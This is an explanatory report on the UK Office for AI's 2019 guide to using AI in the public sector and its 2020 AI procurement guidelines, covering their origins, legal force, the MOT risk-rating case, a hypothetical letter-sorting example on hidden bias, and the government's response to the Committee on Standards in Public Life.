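# The UK Office for AI's guidance for the public sector: the 2019 guide to using AI and the 2020 procurement guidelines

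## Why the two documents were written, by whom, and what force they have

The UK government has published two sets of advice for public bodies considering artificial intelligence. The Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* online in June 2019. It covers deciding whether to use AI and running a project. The *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) cover buying an AI system from a supplier. The Office for AI developed them with three other government bodies and the World Economic Forum. Both documents define AI as digital systems that perform tasks people commonly think require intelligence, but the procurement guidelines mostly concern machine learning, meaning systems that get better at a task through experience.

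Neither document is law. A department breaks no rule by ignoring them, although many of the steps in them are based on laws it must obey.

### The two government units

The Office for AI oversaw UK policy on the adoption of AI. When the two documents appeared, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) ran it jointly. The office also worked with the Open Data Institute in early 2019 on ways to widen access to data without losing public trust, and by 2021 it was preparing a National AI Strategy. The government has since broken up BEIS, and it created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023. A copy of the guidelines page from February 2025 lists that department as a publisher alongside the original three bodies, which suggests it had taken over the document by then. The page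 does not show when the office itself moved or when it stopped being a separate unit.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) was older than the Office for AI and already had established methods and an audience in the public sector. The government created it in 2011 to help departments redesign their services around the people who use them. By 2019 it led the civil service's digital and data profession, and its academy had trained more than 10,000 people. It had also built an online marketplace with the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), which sets up purchasing agreements for the whole public sector. Public bodies had spent £5.7 billion through the marketplace by the end of March 2019.

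### The review that led to the 2019 guide

The guide came out of a review of AI in government. The Chancellor announced the review in the October 2018 Budget, and GDS and the Office for AI carried it out between November 2018 and April 2019. Ministers wanted to know where AI could have the most effect and where investment would bring the greatest benefit. The reviewers worked with teams across government to look for possible uses and obstacles to them. The uses they identified were mostly routine tasks, such as choosing what to inspect, detecting fraud, finding patterns in large amounts of text, rejecting incomplete forms and sending enquiries to the right place.

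In the guide's foreword, three ministers concluded from this work that leaders across the public sector needed to understand the technology better, including its limits. They also found that delivery teams, the people who build and run services, needed more specific guidance on how AI projects differ from others. GDS and the Office for AI wrote the guide to meet these needs. One part deals with assessing, planning and managing AI, another with ethics and safety, and a third gives leaders concrete examples of AI already in use. In one example, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency used AI to look for garages that were not testing vehicles properly, by searching the records of some 40 million MOT tests (compulsory roadworthiness checks) a year.

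The review also turned up obstacles that no guide could remove. The government listed them in its *Government Technology Innovation Strategy* (2019), a plan for emerging technology in general that it published on the same day as the guide:

- Departments had plenty of analysts but far fewer data engineers, who build the systems that analysts depend on, and often did not see that they needed them.
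- Machine learning projects lacked access to data infrastructure, and departments had no consistent way to share data. Records contained errors and missing values, and it was often unclear who owned them.
- Departments had no clear way to pool money for a project that would benefit several of them.
- Some teams could not pay for the upkeep of a model after building it. Many projects had reached the pilot stage and few had gone further.

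The guide therefore addressed only the part of the diagnosis about knowledge. For money, data and staff, departments had to look to the strategy, but many of its commitments were only to review, explore or update something. This matters when judging the guide, because a team could follow it closely and still fail for lack of usable data or a second year's budget.

### Who else had a hand in the guide

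Faculty (2019), an AI company, announced on the day of the launch that it had developed the guide in partnership with the government. It attributed the statement to Oliver Dowden, then minister for implementation, who had spoken at a technology conference that morning. Faculty says it looked for places where the government should invest in AI, then supplied advice on good practice for heads of department and technical leads, drawing on more than 300 commercial projects.

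The government's pages contain less about Faculty's role. The press release, *Minister sets out plan for new technologies to transform public services*, credits the review to GDS and the Office for AI and does not mention Faculty. The closest they come to mentioning it is in the ministers' foreword, which refers to best practice from the commercial sector. It is unclear how much of the text Faculty drafted. Its involvement is not surprising, since few people in government had run AI projects at the time. But Faculty sold AI projects and training, and the guide was partly meant to help officials decide whether they needed an AI project. It seems to us that disclosing Faculty's role would have taken little effort and would have let readers judge for themselves.

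The role of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, is better documented. Ministers credited it by name for the ethics and safety guidance that accompanies the guide.

### From Davos to the procurement guidelines

The procurement guidelines began at Davos in 2018, when the Secretary of State for DCMS agreed to design new approaches to technology policy with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. The department described what followed in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), a reply to the independent committee that advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards in public office. The Office for AI seconded an official to the centre, drafted a white paper with the Forum, and then adapted the result for the UK after a consultation and a pilot.

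The project team held workshops in San Francisco and London to find out why governments struggled to buy AI. According to the overview in the World Economic Forum's *AI procurement in a box*, the toolkit from the same project, public bodies often could not find or use their own data, and officials lacked the expertise to choose between AI products and were unsure about the ethics. Many therefore delayed the purchase or went to a large, well-known supplier, which felt safer. These responses help to explain why the guidelines give so much space to small firms and early contact with the market.

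Companies took part in this work too, this time openly. The World Economic Forum's white paper *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2019) lists project fellows from Deloitte and Salesforce alongside the Office for AI's fellow, and names the software company Splunk as a partner in the workshops.

The Forum released the white paper on 20 September 2019, according to the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*. The Office for AI had its own draft on GOV.UK by early October, when Flood (2019) listed the draft's ten principles in *Government issues guidelines on best AI procurement*. They follow the white paper's ten recommendations almost one for one. The final version of June 2020 also has ten points, but in a different order. The draft opened with the advice to describe a problem and leave the solution to suppliers. The final version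 puts this sixth, after setting a strategy, forming a mixed team, checking the data, assessing benefits and risks, and talking to suppliers early, which is closer to the order in which a buyer would do the work.

The pilot may account for some of these changes. The government planned it for autumn 2019 and mentioned only BEIS in its later reply to the committee. The World Economic Forum (2020) also names the Food Standards Agency as a participant and states that both bodies used the guidelines in actual procurements. Officials held workshops elsewhere in government, including at the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, to see whether commercial teams could apply the advice. The main lesson for the Forum was that principles are an adequate introduction to the ideas but do not give a buyer practical next steps. The Forum's team added a workbook to its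 toolkit, and the UK government developed step-by-step guidance.

The Forum published the two British cases separately, in *AI Procurement in a Box. Pilot case studies from the United Kingdom* (2020). The pilot was limited in two ways. The organisations that wrote the guidelines also ran the test, and no more than about nine months passed between the draft and the final text. That was enough time to try out the advice on preparing and running a tender, but hardly enough to learn whether the advice on monitoring or retiring a system works.

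### The dates in order

Each document exists in more than one version, so references to them can mislead. For instance, Computer Weekly's report on the final procurement guidelines dated the guide to January 2020. That is the date of the version published as a single document, but the guide's web pages are seven months older.

- 10 June 2019: GDS and the Office for AI publish the 2019 guide as a collection of web pages. They add case studies over the following months, the last on 18 October.
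- 20 September 2019: the World Economic Forum publishes its white paper on AI procurement.
- By 9 October 2019: the Office for AI's draft procurement guidelines are on GOV.UK, with a pilot due that autumn.
- 27 January 2020: the 2019 guide appears as a single document.
- 8 June 2020: the government publishes the final procurement guidelines. Their GOV.UK landing page lists no later update.

### Whom the documents address

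The 2019 guide is for the leaders and delivery teams across the public sector whose needs the review had identified. The procurement guidelines are for central government departments, though other public bodies, such as councils and hospital trusts, "may also follow" them. Within departments, the government intended them for commercial staff, chief data and technology officers, digital teams, and analysts. It also hoped that suppliers would read them to learn what public buyers expect.

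The government assumed that these readers already knew procurement law and the ordinary buying process. The guidelines cover only what AI adds to these, so someone new to public purchasing could not run a tender from them alone.

### Advice and legal duties

In its 2021 reply to the committee, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport included the 2019 guide among several "non-regulatory pieces of guidance" that it regarded as the default ways of working with AI and data. The procurement guidelines are also non-regulatory. The government described them as guiding principles, the first of their kind and not exhaustive, and told readers to use commercial judgement and take legal advice where appropriate.

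The wording does not always make the line between advice and law easy to see. The UK Government used "must" in the guidelines for things that no statute spells out, such as setting up oversight of an AI system throughout its life, or giving users an easy way to report suspected unauthorised behaviour. Some real legal duties, by contrast, get only a passing mention. A reader has to know which laws stand behind the text, and four matter most:

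- Data protection law applies to any organisation that handles personal data. It requires an impact assessment before any use of such data that is likely to put people at high risk. It also limits what a buyer may show to bidders, a practical point, since the guidelines invite buyers to consider releasing data during a tender.
- The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It covers a decision to buy or use an AI system as it covers their other functions.
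- The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 requires buyers of services to consider, before they start, how the purchase might improve the well-being of the area.
- Procurement law requires buyers to treat suppliers equally and to keep their demands proportionate. In 2020 the main instrument was the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. New purchases now generally come under the Procurement Act 2023 and the Procurement Regulations 2024, whose terminology the government has adopted in *PPN 017*, a later policy note on AI in procurement. The 2020 guidelines still refer to the old regulations.

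The government later made the guidelines' advice on equality sound firmer than it is. In 2021 it told the committee that the guidelines go beyond the legal requirements, for example by recommending an equality impact assessment in addition to a data protection one. The published text only mentions both assessments in a box of further reading, as "a useful starting point" for thinking about unintended consequences. The equality duty applies whatever the guidelines contain, but a buyer who relied on them alone could easily miss the equality assessment.

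Central departments needed clearance for much of their digital and technology spending under a process known as spend controls, in which GDS reviewed proposals before departments committed the money. This was an administrative rule, not a statute, and it did not apply to local councils. Unlike guidance, however, it could stop a project, because clearance could be refused. In its 2019 strategy, the UK Government undertook to explore using spend controls to make its existing data standards mandatory. It also planned to consider whether assessments of new digital services could check data-intensive projects against the Data Ethics Framework, its general guidance on the ethical use of data. Neither plan made following the AI guide a condition of funding.

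## Deciding whether to use AI and running the project: the 2019 guide

### Whether the job needs AI

The guide begins with what the users of a service need and treats AI as one tool among several that might help. The Government Digital Service and Office for Artificial Intelligence advised teams to consider five questions before choosing it:

- Is there data that contains the necessary information, even if it is hard to find?
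- Is it ethical and safe to use that data, going by the Data Ethics Framework?
- Is it the right sort of data for a model to learn from?
- Is the task so large and repetitive that a person would struggle to do it?
- Would the output give a team information it could act on?

The last question is easy to overlook. A model might predict quite well which applicants will fill in a form wrongly, but the prediction is of little use if nobody has time to contact them.

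The five do not include whether a simpler option would work. The guide discusses that only in its introductory chapter, so a reader who went straight to the chapter on assessing AI would miss it. The example is passports. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text a computer can process, can extract the details from a scanned passport, but a web form where people type in the same details might be more accurate, cheaper and quicker to build. The guide has no figures for either option, so a team would have to do its own comparison. The government has since made the advice to consider simpler options more prominent. Its current page for digital teams, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*, limits AI to cases with an "evidenced user need" and warns that established technologies might work better.

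The benefits of an AI project are hard to specify in advance, so funding is hard to get. GDS and the Office for AI suggested analysing some of the data first and then building the business case around a small proof of concept. Central departments had a particular reason to do this, because the spending controls treated most AI projects as "novel" and so subjected them to close scrutiny.

### Data, build or buy, and responsibility

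The guide lists nine criteria for checking data: accuracy, completeness, uniqueness, timeliness, validity, sufficiency, relevancy, representativeness and consistency. Teams are to use "a combination" of them. The guide does not define the terms or set a pass mark, so the list works mainly as a reminder. The questions for data scientists are more practical, and include whether the team has permission to use the data, how often it is updated, whether it represents the people the results will affect, and whether records can be linked across datasets.

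Poor data can make a model predict badly if it contains no clear pattern, or learn a bias if the pattern is clear but accidental. The bias is harder to notice because the model appears to work. GDS and the Office for AI also warned that most of the government's data sat in old systems with possible biases and poor controls, and that making it usable would often take a lot of work.

The choice between building and buying depends on how unusual the need is, how mature the available products are, and how the system must fit with existing technology. Buying suits common uses such as optical character recognition. For anything more specific, a supplier may have to customise a model heavily or start from scratch, which removes much of the advantage of buying. Building requires data scientists to develop the model and an operations team to keep it running. A bought product still needs work to fit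 into a complete service.

The guide also recommends a responsibility record, which sets out who is responsible for what. An AI system can fail because of the training data, the model's design, the code or the way staff use it, and different people usually handle each of these. An organisation may also keep a central list of its AI systems, with the purpose of each, the people involved, the checks on it and the other teams that rely on it.

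Some of the advice on risk is thin. For a project that shows signs of bias, the remedy in the guide's risk table is to make sure the model is fair and explainable and to monitor its outputs. Apart from the monitoring, this mostly restates the goal.

### Discovery, alpha and beta

The guide fits AI into the usual stages of a government digital project. Discovery tends to take longer and cost more than usual because the team must find out whether its data can support the new use.

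| Stage | Main work | What the team should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Study users' needs, assess and prepare data, assemble the team, choose whether to build or buy | A dataset ready for modelling, a set of measurable features drawn from it, and an assessment of its quality |
| Alpha | Build and compare models | A final model or set of models with a summary of performance, a decision on whether to go on, and a plan for beta |
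| Beta | Connect the model to the service and run it on live data | A working system that informs decisions, a way to monitor it and spot incidents, a measure of the service's success, and evidence that the service is accessible |

The team should include someone who knows the setting where staff will use the results, such as a social worker for a social care project. The guide also lists an ethicist among the possible specialists and suggests at least two data scientists, so they can check each other's experiments.

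Alpha has six steps for a team that builds its own model:

1. Split the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing models, and a test set for a final check.
2. Build a simple baseline model.
3. Build prototypes of more complex models and of the service around them.
4. Test throughout for problems such as overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on anything new.
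5. Evaluate the model on data it has not seen, using a measure that suits the problem.
6. Assess and refine its performance.

Comparing a model with the baseline shows whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. The test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance only if the team doesn't use it until after picking the best model. When choosing a model, the team should also consider how easily people can interpret it and how much it will cost to maintain. A model that is less accurate than a person may still be useful because it works much faster.

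In beta, the team runs the model on live data, keeps evaluating it to see when it needs retraining, and makes sure staff feel able to challenge its results. The team now needs engineers more than data scientists, and GDS and the Office for AI advised keeping both in the team to ease the transition.

### The vehicle-testing case

The guide's MOT example comes from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which oversaw 66,000 testers in 23,000 garages. According to the longer web version of the case, *How the Department for Transport used AI to improve MOT testing*, 300 examiners assessed each garage every one to three years.

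DVSA had no labelled examples of good and bad testers to train a model on. It therefore used a method that looks for outliers, as DVSA's *Getting smart on MOT fraud* (2019) explains. The model compares testers on features such as how many tests they do, how long the tests take and how many vehicles pass, and flags those whose pattern differs from their peers'. DVSA combined this score with past enforcement results to produce a risk rating. An examiner then decides where to go, and any disciplinary action depends on what the examiner finds there.

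The main result the guide reports is a 50% fall in examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits. It does not give the hours before and after, the number of examiners or the period, and it is unclear whether the time was measured or only estimated. DVSA's account, published the same day, gives no figure for preparation time, although the system had been running for six months. It says the system found more cases than the agency would have expected from the old method, including that of a garage owner in Devon who had carried out more than 300 fraudulent MOTs.

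Other publications repeat the 50% figure without explaining how it was calculated, including the Open Contracting Partnership's *Driving artificial intelligence adoption through procurement* and the United Nations publication *Procurement guidelines for smart sustainable cities*, from U4SSC. DVSA's later record of the tool, *MOT Risk Rating* (February 2025), gives the figure little support. It classes the time saved in compiling a monthly list of visits as a minor benefit, lists "N/A" for both model performance and impact assessment, and notes that DVSA is still reviewing the tool's accuracy and effectiveness.

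A large saving is plausible, since a ranked list is easier to work from than a pile of test records. But the figure falls short of the government's current *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions*, which advises evaluators who compare an AI system with business as usual to document the old way of working before the system is introduced. Preparation time also matters less than whether the system finds bad testing, which is its purpose. The web version of the case reports more disciplinary action against garages and infers that standards improved, but gives no numbers. Better targeting would increase disciplinary action, but so might repeated visits to garages with a disciplinary record, since such a record raises a garage's risk score. Sending some examiners to randomly chosen garages and comparing what they found would have helped to separate the two explanations.

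The case is more informative about practical problems. The team checked the model against testers already known to have broken the rules, which was a sensible substitute for labelled data. But according to the Open Contracting Partnership, the team had not fully planned the tool's upkeep at the start, which became a problem once the tool was built. Matters of Testing's *A closer look at MOT risk rating* describes how ratings also fluctuated for testers who did few MOTs, and the agency had to adjust the system.

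### An invented example: sorting letters

In a hypothetical example, a department wants to send each letter from the public to the right team. Its staff have labelled 10,000 old letters with the correct destination, and its data scientists use 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. Their baseline is a keyword rule that, for example, sends any letter containing "refund" to the payments team. The rule misdirects 440 of the test letters (22%), while a trained model misdirects 240 (12%).

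The department would probably go ahead based on those totals. But 100 of the test letters are in Welsh, and the model misdirected 40 of them. Its error rate is 40% for letters in Welsh and about 10.5% for the rest (200 out of 1,900). This difference isn't visible in the overall error rate, which the Welsh letters barely affect because there are so few of them. Even if the model had misdirected all 100, its overall error rate would have been 15%, still comfortably better than the keyword rule's.

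Several steps in the guide could catch the problem. In discovery, the team should ask whether its data represents the people the system will affect. If the training letters have the same mix as the test letters, only about 300 of the 6,000 are in Welsh, which may be too few to learn from. In alpha, the team should check the chosen model for signs of bias. In beta, monitoring might reveal that letters in Welsh keep going astray. But the guide has no instruction to count errors separately for each group, and no list of groups to consider. A team that thought only of bias by sex or ethnicity might never divide the letters by language. Someone who handles the department's post would be more likely to think of it, which is a good reason to include them on the team.

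The guide also leaves the team to decide what to do next. The team could pass letters in Welsh to staff, which seems manageable at 5% of the post, collect more Welsh letters and retrain the model, or delay the launch. It should find out how the keyword rule performs on the same 100 letters. If the keywords are all English, the rule may do even worse than the model, and keeping it would not help people who write in Welsh.

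Retraining would create another problem, which the guide does not cover. Once the team has changed the model in response to the test results, those 2,000 letters are no longer an independent check, and the team needs new ones. It would have been better to look for the difference in the validation set.

### The ethics chapter

The guide's last chapter summarises a much longer work from the Alan Turing Institute, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019). That work organised its advice in three layers, from general values to day-to-day procedure.

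The first layer is the SUM Values, named because they support, underwrite and motivate responsible work. Teams are meant to use them to discuss whether a project should go ahead. *Respect* means protecting people's ability to make free and informed decisions about their own lives. *Connect* means preserving human contact and hearing a wide range of people during the design. *Care* means looking after the wellbeing of everyone affected, and *protect* means guarding equal treatment and the public interest, including that of future generations. Leslie accepted that the values can conflict and left teams to weigh them case by case.

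The FAST Track Principles form the second layer and apply to the system itself:

- **Fairness.** The team uses representative data, leaves unreasonable factors out of the model, checks the results for discrimination, and trains staff to use the system without bias. Leslie warned about staff who trust a system too readily and about staff who ignore it.
- **Accountability.** People answer for every part of the work, from design to use, and the team keeps records that allow others to check it.
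- **Sustainability.** The team considers the system's effects on people and society, and keeps it accurate, reliable, secure and robust. This includes watching for changes in the world that make the training data out of date.
- **Transparency.** The team can explain a result in plain language to the person it affects, and can justify both the result and the process behind it.

Fairness is the hardest of these to define. Leslie listed six formal definitions of a fair outcome and warned that they conflict. Suppose the letter-sorting model also sends some letters to an urgent queue. Under one definition, it should send the same share of Welsh and English letters there. Under another, it should identify the same share of the urgent letters in each language. If a larger proportion of letters are urgent in Welsh than in English, a model that made no mistakes would satisfy the second definition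 and fail the first. Leslie advised the team to choose a definition that suits the case and publish it, with an explanation, in a "Fairness Position Statement".

The third layer, the process-based governance framework, is a plan for putting the values and principles into practice. It sets out who does what at each stage, when the team will reassess the system, and how it will record its work.

Leslie also wanted teams to carry out a Stakeholder Impact Assessment three times. They would do the first at the start of alpha, to decide whether the project is ethically acceptable, the second before launch, when they would publish the assessment, and the third after the system goes live, following a public consultation. The guide's summary leaves out both this assessment and the fairness statement, which is a serious omission because they were among the most concrete things in Leslie's text. Officials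 who read only the summary would learn that they should be aware of a system's effects on people, but not that they should assess those effects in writing and publish the result.

The amount of work should depend on the risk. The guide contrasts a spam filter with a model that identifies vulnerable children. Leslie also contrasted image recognition for sorting mail with facial recognition in policing. The invented example suggests some caution here, because even a mail-sorting system can serve one group much worse than another.

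### The Committee's verdict

The Committee on Standards in Public Life reviewed the guide a few months after its launch, as part of an inquiry into whether AI threatened openness, accountability and objectivity in public office. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), concluded that existing public standards still worked and that the UK did not need a new AI regulator. But it found notable deficiencies in the rules for AI in the public sector, and an urgent need for guidance and regulation on transparency and data bias.

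The Committee called the guide the most significant work published so far towards the government's ambition to lead in responsible innovation, and liked that it included ethics in every stage of a project. Some contributors had doubts about who had produced it. Emma Carmel, a social policy academic at the University of Bath, pointed out that the Office for AI was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The Committee accepted the concern as valid but thought the guide showed a commitment to ethics because it presented AI as a tool of limited use.

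The Committee based the two parts of its first recommendation on its criticisms. Government bodies had endorsed three sets of principles: Leslie's values and principles, the Data Ethics Framework, and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But nobody had explained how they fitted together. The Committee feared "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that suit what it already does. It wanted the government to identify and promote the principles that applied, and to explain the purpose, scope and standing of each set.

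The Committee also wanted the guidance made easier to use and promoted extensively. Leslie's document was nearly 100 pages long and required more technical knowledge than the leaders of a council, school or police force could reasonably be expected to have, even though it was written for leaders. The Committee thought the document would work better as a source for sector-specific guidance.

Better guidance alone would not have satisfied the Committee, because public bodies were free to ignore it. The Committee compared healthcare, where new technology enters a system that already has clinical trials and reporting standards, with policing, which had no clear process for evaluating or buying tools such as facial recognition. The evidence it received suggested that most of the public sector was more like policing. Its objection that guidance was optional seems to us the most important of its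 criticisms, because even a clearer guide would mainly help teams that already wanted to do the work well.

### The government's reply

The government replied fifteen months later, on 19 May 2021. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport agreed that the number and variety of principles might cause confusion. It sorted them by context, assigning the OECD principles to international commitments, the procurement guidelines to buying, and the Data Ethics Framework and the 2019 guide to everyday work with data and AI. It had also published a web page listing the available guidance, and it acknowledged that more work was needed to keep that guidance up to date and centred on users.

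This only partly met the first part of the recommendation. Sorting the principles by context gives some idea of their purpose, but the contexts overlap. A department that buys an AI system and then runs it needs both the procurement guidelines and the everyday guidance. The government did not specify in its reply which should prevail if they differ, and it did not choose one set to promote to the public.

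The reply was even weaker on the second part, with no commitment to shorten or simplify the guide and no plan to promote it beyond the web page. The guide's GOV.UK collection page lists no update after October 2019, four months before the Committee reported. However, the government's 2021 AI strategy made updating Leslie's guidance a "key action". According to *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), this resulted in a series of eight workbooks. They may be easier to use than the original guidance, but they are not shorter.

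The Committee had also recommended making assessments of AI's effects on public standards mandatory and publishing them. Leslie had likewise advised teams to publish their assessments. The department pointed to the questions and scoring system in the Data Ethics Framework but did not agree to make assessments mandatory.

*Lord Evans to PM Adviser on AI* records that the Committee's chair later wrote to ministers for an update on all eight of its recommendations to government. In March 2025, CDDO, the government's central digital office, still described the guidance as "complex and hard to navigate" in *Developing frameworks and tools to support responsible data and AI use* (2025). That December, the government announced a single ethics framework for data and AI, in Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). This is closer to what the Committee had wanted, but it came almost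 six years after the recommendation.

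## Buying an AI system: the 2020 procurement guidelines

The procurement guidelines present much of their material twice, first as ten headline considerations and then in four stages, from early planning to the end of the contract. Most of the practical advice is in the stages.

### Preparation and planning

The UK Government wanted departments to include AI in their technology and data strategies before buying it, so that they could share lessons and perhaps combine their demand. The team that then prepares the purchase should include commercial and data specialists and people who know the service, and its members should come from varied backgrounds.

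The team assesses its data before approaching suppliers, because a buyer with no usable data has little reason to discuss AI. It corrects the flaws it can and plans for the rest. If it can't make a thorough assessment, it should require one in the invitation to tender. That is a sensible fallback, but bidders then have to price the work without knowing the state of the data.

Buyers may also release data during the tender, as long as all suppliers get the same data at the same time. The World Economic Forum gave more detail in its toolkit's longer guidelines, advising buyers to release a representative sample of any sensitive data, set a date for deleting it and get written confirmation that it has been deleted. In one of the toolkit's cases, Bahrain's digital authority gave companies synthetic records that kept the real totals but hid personal information.

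The team starts the impact assessment before it knows which system it will buy, so the first version cannot be complete. The assessment covers the public benefit, the effects on people, possible bias, unintended consequences and the cost over the system's life. The team reviews it at "go/no go" points and after any substantial change to the design. The guidelines do not specify who can stop the project. The Forum wanted a risk owner with the power to decide. This seems better to us because a manager under pressure to deliver is unlikely to cancel their own project. Stopping after the contract is signed could also be expensive unless the contract lets the buyer leave. The guidelines do not mention this.

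Early talks with suppliers help the team find out whether AI could solve the problem. The team should seek out small firms and charities as well as large companies, and must not shape the specification to suit any one supplier.

### Routes to market

A public body rarely has to start from nothing, because CCS and others have already set up ways to buy. These were some of the main ones in 2020, according to the guidelines, the Forum's toolkit and the Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer Needs*, a document for suppliers of AI:

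| Route | What it suits |
|---|---|
| G-Cloud | Ready-made software that runs in the cloud |
| Digital Outcomes and Specialists | Custom development in which the buyer receives all the intellectual property |
| Spark | New technology that departs radically from existing products |
| AI dynamic purchasing system | AI services of most kinds, from a first study of the problem to licences and support |
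| Innovation partnership | A product that the market does not yet offer |
| GovTech Catalyst | A public problem for which five companies get up to £50,000 each to build prototypes, and two then get up to £500,000 each to develop a product |

A buyer on the AI dynamic purchasing system filters suppliers by the kind of help it needs, the type of AI and the sector, with a further filter for medical technology. It must then invite every matching supplier to compete. The list is valid for only two working days because new suppliers can join at any time, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Government Commercial Agency (CCS's name since April 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions' *Order Form* (2021), for example, records a purchase for a trial of job matching in Universal Credit.

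Official sources give different dates for the system's opening. The Crown Commercial Service (2020) announced on 5 August that it was setting the system up. A contract notice and the *DPS Appointment Form*, both from the Crown Commercial Service, give 3 September 2020 as the start date, but its chief executive later dated the launch to December. The September date is better supported because it appears in the contract documents, and it is unclear where the December date comes from. Either way, the guidelines recommended the system in June, before anyone could use it.

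The Crown Commercial Service (CCS) has described the system as setting a baseline ethical standard for suppliers. This appears to mean a letter of understanding that suppliers sign, in which CCS expects them to be able to describe their approach to privacy and security and to keep meeting government standards as these develop. Suppliers also agree that, if a buyer has said that a purchase has an ethical dimension, they will bid only if they are willing to deliver that part too, so much depends on the buyer raising the subject. The baseline seems to rely more on promises from suppliers than on testing suppliers. CCS slides contrast the "basic supplier compliance checks" for dynamic purchasing systems with the "rigorous evaluation" for most of its framework agreements.

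The system also fits awkwardly with the advice to stay open to other solutions, because a department that uses it has already decided to buy AI and has to choose a type of AI before it sees any bids. A department that is still unsure would be safer using a more general route.

### Publication: describing the problem

The UK Government advised buyers to describe the problem and the performance they need, and to let suppliers propose the technology. The invitation to tender should explain why AI seems relevant, list known flaws in the data and name any existing systems that the new one must work with.

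DVSA had bought its vehicle-testing system in this way. The World Economic Forum reports that the agency described the results it wanted in its invitation to tender and did not ask for AI. It only realised what AI could do when it read the bids. DVSA was using the system before the draft guidelines appeared, so the case supports the advice but does not show that the guidelines helped anyone follow it.

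India's patent office had more trouble. Its tender required models that were 75% accurate, but did not define accuracy or supply past data for training and testing. The office dropped the requirement after bidders raised concerns.

As an illustration, return to the invented department that sorts letters. A technical specification might read:

> The supplier shall provide a neural network that sorts incoming letters with at least 90% accuracy.

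This excludes simpler methods and, like the Indian tender, does not define accuracy. The department could write a problem statement instead:

> Staff read every letter from the public and pass it to the team that should answer it. We want letters to reach the teams sooner, with no more than 15 in every 100 going to the wrong team in either English or Welsh. We have 10,000 letters that staff have labelled with the correct team, but only about 500 are in Welsh. All bidders will receive the same sample of these letters, without personal details. They may propose any method, with or without AI.

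It could then ask bidders three evaluation questions:

1. What data have you used to build your system, where did it come from, and how would you make up for the small number of Welsh letters?
2. When does your system make the most mistakes, and how would you measure its errors in each language before and after launch?
3. What would you hand over at the end of the contract so that another supplier could run the system, and under what licence?

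The model in the earlier example would meet this target for English but miss it badly for Welsh. The questions about training data and mistakes follow the guidelines, which also suggest asking how the supplier chose the model's variables and considering whether to require an independent audit. The handover question is more specific than anything in the guidelines.

The invitation should also cover intellectual property. A project often produces a new algorithm or adapts an existing one, for example by retraining it on the department's data. The guidelines leave the buyer to consider who should own the result and who could make best use of it. They set no default, so an inexperienced buyer may accept the supplier's usual terms.

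The principle for liability is that each risk should go to whoever can manage it best. The department is generally responsible for how it uses the system and for access to data, while the supplier may be responsible for technical quality and security. This does not settle every case. If letters in Welsh are sent to the wrong place, for example, the cause could be that the department's data included too few of them or that the supplier failed to test each language. The contract would need to make someone responsible for that test.

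### Selection, contract and end of life

The same mixed team evaluates the bids. It looks for signs of good practice, such as examples of how a supplier has applied its ethics policy, tests under a range of conditions, and a definition of acceptable performance. It also reviews the skills and diversity of the people who would do the work. The government warned buyers not to expect a complete plan, since the system will change during the project. That is realistic, but bids without complete plans are harder to compare, because two suppliers can describe equally good intentions.

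Neither the web version of the guidelines nor the UK Government's PDF includes scoring weights or model contract clauses. The two texts are almost identical, apart from a misprint in the PDF that puts the title of the fourth consideration above the tenth.

After launch, the buyer needs to keep testing the model, because it can become less accurate. It should agree with the supplier how to monitor performance, keep logs for audits, and make sure staff can use the system once the supplier leaves. The guidelines also recommend process-based governance, Leslie's plan of roles and checks. They do not specify how often to test or what to do if the model falls below the agreed standard. A contract would need a threshold, a deadline for repairs and a remedy if the supplier misses that deadline.

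The brief advice on end of life is that the contract should define what each side does when the system closes and what happens to the data. The guidelines don't address whether the supplier may keep a model trained on public data. The World Economic Forum advised governments never to let suppliers keep the data itself, but a supplier could delete every letter and still sell a sorting model trained on them.

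### What "AI Procurement in a Box" adds

The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box. Workbook* (2020), which turns the principles into practical steps, contains three main tools for buyers.

One is a checklist for applying each guideline, and another is a risk assessment with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data is sensitive and whether the buyer has the skills to judge the system's performance. The answers show which requirements matter most. A grid then matches kinds of product to where the data may be stored and how much of the processing the buyer needs to understand. If the data can be held elsewhere and the buyer does not need to understand the processing in detail, an ordinary online service may be enough.

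The most useful tool for a tender is a set of sample requirements, with about 70 points to look for in suppliers' answers. For instance, evaluators should check whether a supplier can describe how it will compare error rates between groups. This check would help reveal the problem with Welsh letters and is more concrete than the 2019 guide's advice to look for bias.

The World Economic Forum did not include numerical weights or model contract clauses in these tools. It advised giving ethics a "non-trivial" weight, and giving extra weight to the supplier's understanding of the problem when a project is in an area of public interest. Dubai's electricity and water authority, another of the cases, used seven weighted criteria, but the case study doesn't give the weights.

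The workbook's risk assessment refers to requirements 4.5 and 6.1, which are numbered 5.5 and 6.6 in the list. The sample questions also assume that the developer will obtain people's consent before processing their data. UK public bodies usually rely instead on their need to carry out a public task as the legal basis, so a British buyer should get legal advice before copying that part.

### Black boxes and vendor lock-in

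The guidelines tell buyers to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose workings people cannot follow. One reason is accountability, since staff need to understand a result before they can defend or correct it. The UK Government also reasoned that explainable outputs reduce vendor lock-in, because other suppliers can interpret them and are more likely to be able to take over the system.

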